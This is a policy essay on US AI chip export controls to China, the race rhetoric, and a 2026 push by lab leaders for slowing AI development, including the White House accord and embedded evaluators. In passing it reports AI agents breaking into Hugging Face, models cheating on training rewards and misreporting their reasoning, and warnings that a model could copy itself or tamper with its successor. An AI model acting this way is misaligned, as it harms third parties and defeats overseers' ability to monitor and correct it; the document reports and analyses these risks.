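People who want faster AI development often argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that fully believed this would keep its best AI chips from Chinese labs, however much the sales were worth. But American policy has changed direction several times since 2022, which makes chip exports a good test of how far national rivalry drives the race.

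### Why governments control chips

A government can restrict the sale of chips more easily than the movement of researchers or the spread of methods, because chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest details. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been.

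A chip shortage slows a lab without stopping it. In the equation Tadepalli used, a lab with the same researchers but half the research compute would make software progress about 73% as fast. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that chip smuggling is reportedly widespread and that labs increasingly improve their models through better algorithms. But labs also need chips to test algorithms, so this last point is weaker than it looks.

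### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration bans sales of the best AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It extends the ban to chips that Nvidia had designed to avoid the first one |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of the H20, a weaker chip made to fit the 2023 limits |
| July–August 2025 | It allows H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue |
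| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200, with 25% for the government |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries |

The government had already sent Nvidia and its competitor AMD letters limiting some exports in August 2022, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The October rule covered chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips.

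The 2023 rules closed that gap. They rely mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the rules would have covered a chip of its size. The chip was still useful for running finished models, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory.

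The ban on the H20 lasted three months, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of national security experts when sales resumed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

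The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, almost seven times that of the H20. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips passed through the United States, where the government collected a 25% import tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Yet Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Both reports can be true, because China can still block chips that the United States has licensed for export.

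Larger deliveries followed. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) puts sales of H200-generation chips to China at $2.4 billion in the third quarter, about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, or roughly 5% of the compute that OpenAI was using in December 2025. The federal government's 25% share of those sales is $600 million, which it spends in less than an hour, so the payments explain little about why it agreed.

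Its trade dispute with China is a better explanation. In late 2025 the two countries agreed to a truce in which China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. A year later Trump acknowledged a similar trade-off over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He said Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Trump's admission is strong evidence that rivalry over AI was only one of the government's aims, because he had good reason to look tough.

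### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and banned in China. An export lawyer cited in the article thinks the training may have happened abroad.

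The new rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites, though this would be more useful for serving customers than for training a large model.

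Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), American companies can avoid this requirement by filing monthly reports, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

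The Commerce Department issued the rule but said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), calls ordinary AI chips "super intelligence" chips.

The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. A day after the announcement, Nvidia said it had stopped selling the H200 to China, although it still had permission to do so. The scandal and pressure from Congress explain the timing of this tougher policy at least as well as any new fear of Chinese AI.

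### Chips for the Gulf

The Trump administration has also approved large exports to the Gulf, where governments have cheap energy and money to invest. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a huge group of data centres in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

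Firm approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. Each chip has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so the two approvals together covered the equivalent of about 175,000 H100s. That is roughly twice the computing power of the H200s Nvidia sold to China in the third quarter of 2026.

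Supporters of selling chips to the Gulf states argued that these countries would buy from China if America refused them, and that Gulf money would help pay for American data centres. Critics feared that the chips could end up serving Chinese companies, or that authoritarian governments would gain power over an important technology. The Emirati company G42 had close ties to Chinese suppliers before it agreed to remove their equipment. The deals offered American labs more places to build and more investors, so the sales could speed up AI development whether or not they weakened China.

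### Who wants to sell, and who does not

Nvidia argues that America wins if the world's developers depend on its chips. Programmers write AI software for particular hardware, so a Chinese lab that uses Nvidia's has less reason to help a Chinese chipmaker improve its own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". David Sacks took much the same view while he was Trump's AI adviser.

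Anthropic opposes selling AI chips to China. Dario Amodei has warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, and many security analysts agree. In this view, selling chips adds to China's computing power immediately, while any dependence on American chips it creates is uncertain and may not last.

Beijing's behaviour weakens Nvidia's case. According to Technopolis News, Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones. When Beijing did admit the H200, it let in only some of the chips the United States had licensed. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 chips each, but the companies had to keep most of them outside the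 mainland. This suited Beijing because Chinese labs could use American chips abroad while Chinese chipmakers kept most of the domestic market.

China was already pursuing self-reliance in chips in 2014, when it set up a large state fund for the industry. The first US controls on AI chips came eight years later. They probably strengthened China's policy, as Nvidia says, but selling more chips now would be unlikely to make Beijing abandon it.

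Nvidia's position matches its financial interest. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the November rule could cost the company $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue over the next year. Even the low estimate is more than four times what Nvidia's licensed sales to China would bring in at the third quarter's rate, so the overseas data centres mattered more to Nvidia than the H200 deal did.

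Anthropic's position also helps its business, because Chinese labs with fewer chips are weaker competitors. But in September 2025 the company stopped selling Claude to companies under Chinese ownership, which an executive said would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It has also criticised Nvidia's exports, even though Nvidia supplies it with chips and owns some of its shares.

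Anthropic was less strict about taking money from the Gulf. In a leaked memo of July 2025, Amodei told staff that accepting it would probably enrich dictators, but that staying at the frontier without it would be much harder. Investment funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi have since bought shares in the company. Anthropic therefore set aside its objection to helping authoritarian governments when that objection would have limited its growth.

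Microsoft and Amazon have interests on both sides of the debate over selling AI chips to China. A trade association that represents them has opposed stronger export controls. But in 2025 both companies supported a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, which would have helped Microsoft and Amazon buy scarce chips.

### Is China racing towards AGI?

RAND, an American research organisation, divides national competition in AI into five races, including one to develop AGI and another to use AI throughout the economy. China's official plans fit the race to use AI much better. Its AI+ Initiative of August 2025 sets targets of 70% adoption of AI-powered devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, according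 to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has called it only a step towards superintelligence. But these companies spend much less than their American rivals. In February 2025 Alibaba promised about $53 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Amazon spent that much in about two months in the third quarter of 2026. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, less than a sixth of what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI by 2023.

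Transformer also points out that Beijing has not gathered the country's chips into one national project. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because American companies are racing without a state project and Chinese companies could do the same. Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips and investors more than a lack of interest.

Chinese models are fairly close behind American ones. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In autumn 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but was ahead of Meta's standard Muse Wonder. The real gap may be larger, since American labs sometimes use a model internally for months before releasing it.

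Chinese labs can keep up on much less money partly because they can read American research and train on the answers that American models give. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect such answers from Claude. Anthropic gains from portraying Chinese labs as copycats, but if the accusation is even partly true, a slowdown in America would slow China too, and the common claim that China would race past a cautious America is exaggerated.

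### "Beat China" as an argument against rules

American companies have used competition with China to oppose regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have made labs test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but gave other reasons, so the warning may not have been decisive.

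Competition with China has since become an argument for other policies too. OpenAI's 2025 advice to the White House mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and cites the competition as a reason to build data centres faster and relax copyright rules. According to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman made a similar case in 2017, when he told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

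The argument that regulation would help China can be useful to AI companies and still be true, but it is a weak objection to some rules. California's current law, SB 53, takes up very little of a lab's compute or researchers' time. China also regulates its own labs, and since 2023 has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, largely to control political content. Sacks and Nvidia, meanwhile, cited competition with China as a reason to sell chips to Chinese companies. Selling 80,000 H200s would do much more to erode a lead over China than requiring a few pages of safety reporting.

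### Whether the talk creates the race

In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that both an AI race and talk of one could be dangerous. Either might encourage people to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. If each side believes the other is rushing, both may rush, even if neither wanted to at first.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race with China would expose the United States to three dangers: it might lose, the race might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of the AI. They think China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, but that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They cite the sale of H200 chips to China as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either.

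There is little direct evidence that talk of a race has changed Chinese policy. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said America's new AI plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance, made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. This is one person's account, and the supporting sources are not fully independent of each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for their claim that Americans largely invented the race.

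The United States and China are arguably rivals in AI whether or not anyone calls it a race. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, both countries want AI for their armed forces, and even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes in strategy. Beijing would also have reason to respond to export controls if American officials never mentioned a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which controls and Chinese retaliation each provoke stronger measures from the other side.

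Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund that profits from the AI boom, argued in 2024 that a large lead over China would make America safer because the country could use up part of that lead working on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before America got that far, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead this way.

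Armstrong and colleagues' formula defines a leader's safety as its lead divided by enmity. Withholding chips from China could make the leader safer by increasing its lead, but if the policy doubled both the lead and the enmity, safety would not improve.

Judging by their behaviour, competition with China seems to hurry American labs less than their leaders' speeches imply. Google's "code red", Meta's hiring campaign and OpenAI's hurry to prove Navier–Stokes were all responses to American competitors. The clearest exception came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a cheap model that could reason through problems step by step, and Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Even then, OpenAI was responding to a product that its customers could use instead of ChatGPT, and an American start-up could also have made such a product.

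## The call for a slowdown and the White House accord

In the summer of 2026, many employees of the leading labs began to argue openly that AI was advancing too fast. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the prisoner's dilemma of the title, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would rather slow down together than race each other.

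On 12 September, Dario Amodei adopted the employees' argument. By that evening, leaders at OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. The next three months tested whether competing labs could act on that agreement and slow the race.

### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

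Pacing, as Amodei describes it, means that labs keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Safety researchers can learn much more from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

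His plan has three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team of outsiders continuing access like that of its employees. The team checks whether the lab keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and examines how the lab trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
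3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and look for ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to require it of other labs. Evaluators could later check whether a lab was keeping a promise to slow down, though they do not slow it by themselves.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the international agreements Amodei had in mind. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, but he compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each country able to deter the other.

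Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites an estimate from Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that this lead has shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. On that estimate, the second step could gain about half a year, much less than the year or two Amodei wants. The limit may be looser, since a slowdown in America would probably slow Chinese labs too.

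### Support, suspicion and hostility

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the responses on 12 September, and *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Altman's post in full.

| Who | Response | Specific commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We need to pace the frontier" | Outside evaluators with employee-like access, and no share listing in 2026 |
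| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is right, but the details need work | None |

Musk and Hassabis gave up very little by agreeing. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. No lab paused, and he announced xAI less than four months later. Altman gave up more by delaying OpenAI's listing, although the company also had financial reasons to wait.

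The labs had a political motive too. The congressional elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it did not choose.

The Trump administration had shown little interest in slowing the labs. In March Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said that labs overtaking each other every week was "a blessing", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). On the night Amodei's essay was published, David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the call for a slowdown was an election stunt or a bid for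 "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Dave Karpf also suspected regulatory capture, but he wanted more government involvement. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepted that Amodei was sincere but objected that Anthropic was winning the race, that every part of the plan would benefit the company, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay its listing.

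Gan's model of the race supports part of this objection. A rule that delays every lab equally leaves their order unchanged, so it protects whoever is ahead when it begins. But any common limit would have this effect, and the effect doesn't show that the limit is a bad idea. Musk, Altman and Hassabis also endorsed the plan, even though it might have left their labs behind Anthropic.

Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is stronger. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who works beside much better-paid Anthropic staff may eventually want a job there. Without government enforcement, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's fraud came to light.

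### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

American competition law makes the second step of Amodei's plan risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition, but treat some kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output usually belong to this second group. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products for a time.

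The risk depends on how labs arrange the pause. The table follows Felstead's analysis of four designs by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

| Design | How it works | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have made no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to pause when any lab's model fails tests for dangerous abilities | High, because a court could treat it as illegal per se |
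| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, because one lab's failed test still limits the others' output |
| Legal requirement | A law orders labs to pause | None, because the labs are obeying the law |

Commitments, inspections and penalties would help labs trust a pause, but they would also help a court establish that the labs had made an illegal agreement. Courts might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic AI risks. Still, a lab's lawyers would have to consider the possibility of years in court and damages of three times the harm.

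The government could reduce the antitrust risk by issuing guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. An article in Lawfare suggests that new guidelines could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. To cover a pause, they would also need to describe which arrangements qualify. State attorneys general and private companies could still sue.

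A law could give firmer protection. In July 2026 two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect labs that jointly delay developing or releasing AI because of certain serious risks, including a substantial loss of human control and some kinds of self-improvement. Labs would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. A lab that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address those risks.

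Just Security's article supports the bill, and its authors advised the sponsors. They argue that the bill's conditions would make abuse very unlikely. But if a slowdown would also protect a lab's lead, the lab could find "only" hard to prove.

The barrier already affects even modest delays. An executive order asks labs to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. Several labs might be willing to allow more time if their rivals did the same, but such an agreement could look like a limit on output.

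Even so, the law allows each lab to slow down on its own, and Altman said OpenAI did not need an exemption before it addressed safety. Felstead notes that courts have declined to treat competitors as conspirators merely because they watch and respond to each other. Labs might therefore slow down together without a contract, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The main difficulty is that labs cannot easily see what happens inside a rival lab.

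### The accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

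- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees this work and receives reports from staff and auditors.

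The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and left open whether to turn the four layers into law later. Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties, does not require companies to publish their audits, and does not address how fast they may develop AI. It therefore includes a weaker form of Amodei's first step, without employee-like access, and neither of the other two.

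The accord's signatories had already adopted several of its practices, including controls against cyberattacks, though these controls did not always work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The accord could still make a difference at companies that had no outside auditor or independent board committee.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Sacks defended it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety under Trump's leadership. This fit his earlier dare, since he had wanted labs to act without being forced. Self-policing was also quicker than legislation, as Congress still had only proposals in December. Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

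In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because a lab still gains as much from arriving early as it did before. Better audits could make safety research more productive, but labs would use some of that benefit to go faster. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the labs' original speed. But the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, which would bring the chance back up to 66% and undo about a quarter of the improvement.

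A voluntary promise to slow down would also fail in the model, because each lab would gain by breaking it. But Gan does not model how well monitoring and oversight work. An auditor who discovered that nobody was watching a dangerous test could prevent an accident without changing the labs' speed. The model supports Amodei's view that the accord was incomplete more than the view that it was useless.

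### What the labs did next

Anthropic quickly brought in independent evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from the non-profit METR had started work with employee-like access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic could require them to remove some sensitive findings.

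The team soon ran into this restriction. On 5 November it published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

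Anthropic had a good reason for its secrecy, since rivals should not learn how to go faster from a report meant to help slow the race. But the secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to check that Anthropic is slowing down. Evaluators might be able to solve this by publishing a few agreed measures of speed without explaining the methods behind them.

OpenAI took longer and promised less access. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. If OpenAI now judges its obligations by the accord instead of the pledge, the accord gave it an easier standard to meet. But OpenAI called this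 a first phase, so it may still widen the assessors' access.

Later in November OpenAI published figures on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model improves. Mowshowitz called the publication an excellent sign. Such figures give competitors at least a rough idea of one another's progress, which they would need in order to slow down together without a contract.

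The signatories kept launching products. OpenAI announced a new personal assistant on the day of the signing, and Meta released Muse Wonder two weeks later. Companies had probably done most of the work on these products before September, so the launches do not show that the call for a slowdown failed. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Each company made its own decision, and neither has published enough to show how much its research slowed.

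### Keeping the strongest models inside the labs

By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two labs (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). These people said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Training by trial and error had taught models to cheat for higher scores, and some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

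The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff. But any who own shares were speaking against their own financial interest, which makes their warnings more credible. Neither company disputed the main claim in its published reply. Altman had also praised a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, calling it the most important thing the company had published in some time.

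Some employees wanted to stop training new models, while others wanted to keep the strongest ones for internal use. A lab that withheld its best model would lose sales revenue that helps pay for chips, and it would lose customers if a rival released something better.

But most of the other rewards would remain. Anthropic gained worldwide attention for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with a model it had not released. A lab could use its best model to write code, design experiments and build a successor. It could also sell the results through products for business or science without giving customers the model. Serving fewer customers might even free up more chips for research.

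Much of the danger also remains when a company uses a model only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model could run unauthorized copies of itself inside a company, or tamper with its successor's training, long before anyone outside tested it. Apollo stood to benefit from this argument because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the break-in supports its point. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

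If labs stopped releasing their best models, the race could also become harder to stop. Each lab would have to guess how far ahead its rivals were, and this sort of secrecy undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Chinese labs could not learn from the answers of models they could not use. That might lengthen the American lead and give democracies more time to slow down, provided that American labs did not use the extra time to race each other.

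### Which obstacle mattered most

China mattered least in these months, because no one had tried a slowdown long enough to use up the American lead. Meserole estimated that American labs could have delayed for two months and stayed ahead. China would be a much larger obstacle to the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei wants.

Money was a stronger obstacle, especially for Anthropic, which had enormous spending commitments. But money mainly discourages a lab from slowing down alone. OpenAI paused training after the break-in and postponed its listing, which showed that a lab can accept some delay. As in Gan's model, the labs might even earn more as a group if they all slowed down and none of them cheated.

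Private promises were not enough because rivals did not trust each other. The evaluators began to address this problem, but their evidence was secret, so rivals had little to check. Competitors in other industries follow common rules without trusting each other because a government enforces them.

Politics was probably the decisive obstacle in late 2026, because the government could have dealt with both the distrust and the competition law. It had already shown it could affect the timing of releases. Just Security reports that the government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days, and that OpenAI initially limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In September, senior figures at four leading labs said they supported a slower pace, but the White House then produced an accord that did not mention speed.

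The labs share some of the responsibility. They signed the accord, and Anthropic's draft bill was a poor way to control the pace of research because it let the government block only imminent dangers. The White House never offered a binding speed limit, so no lab had to show whether it would accept one that cost it money.
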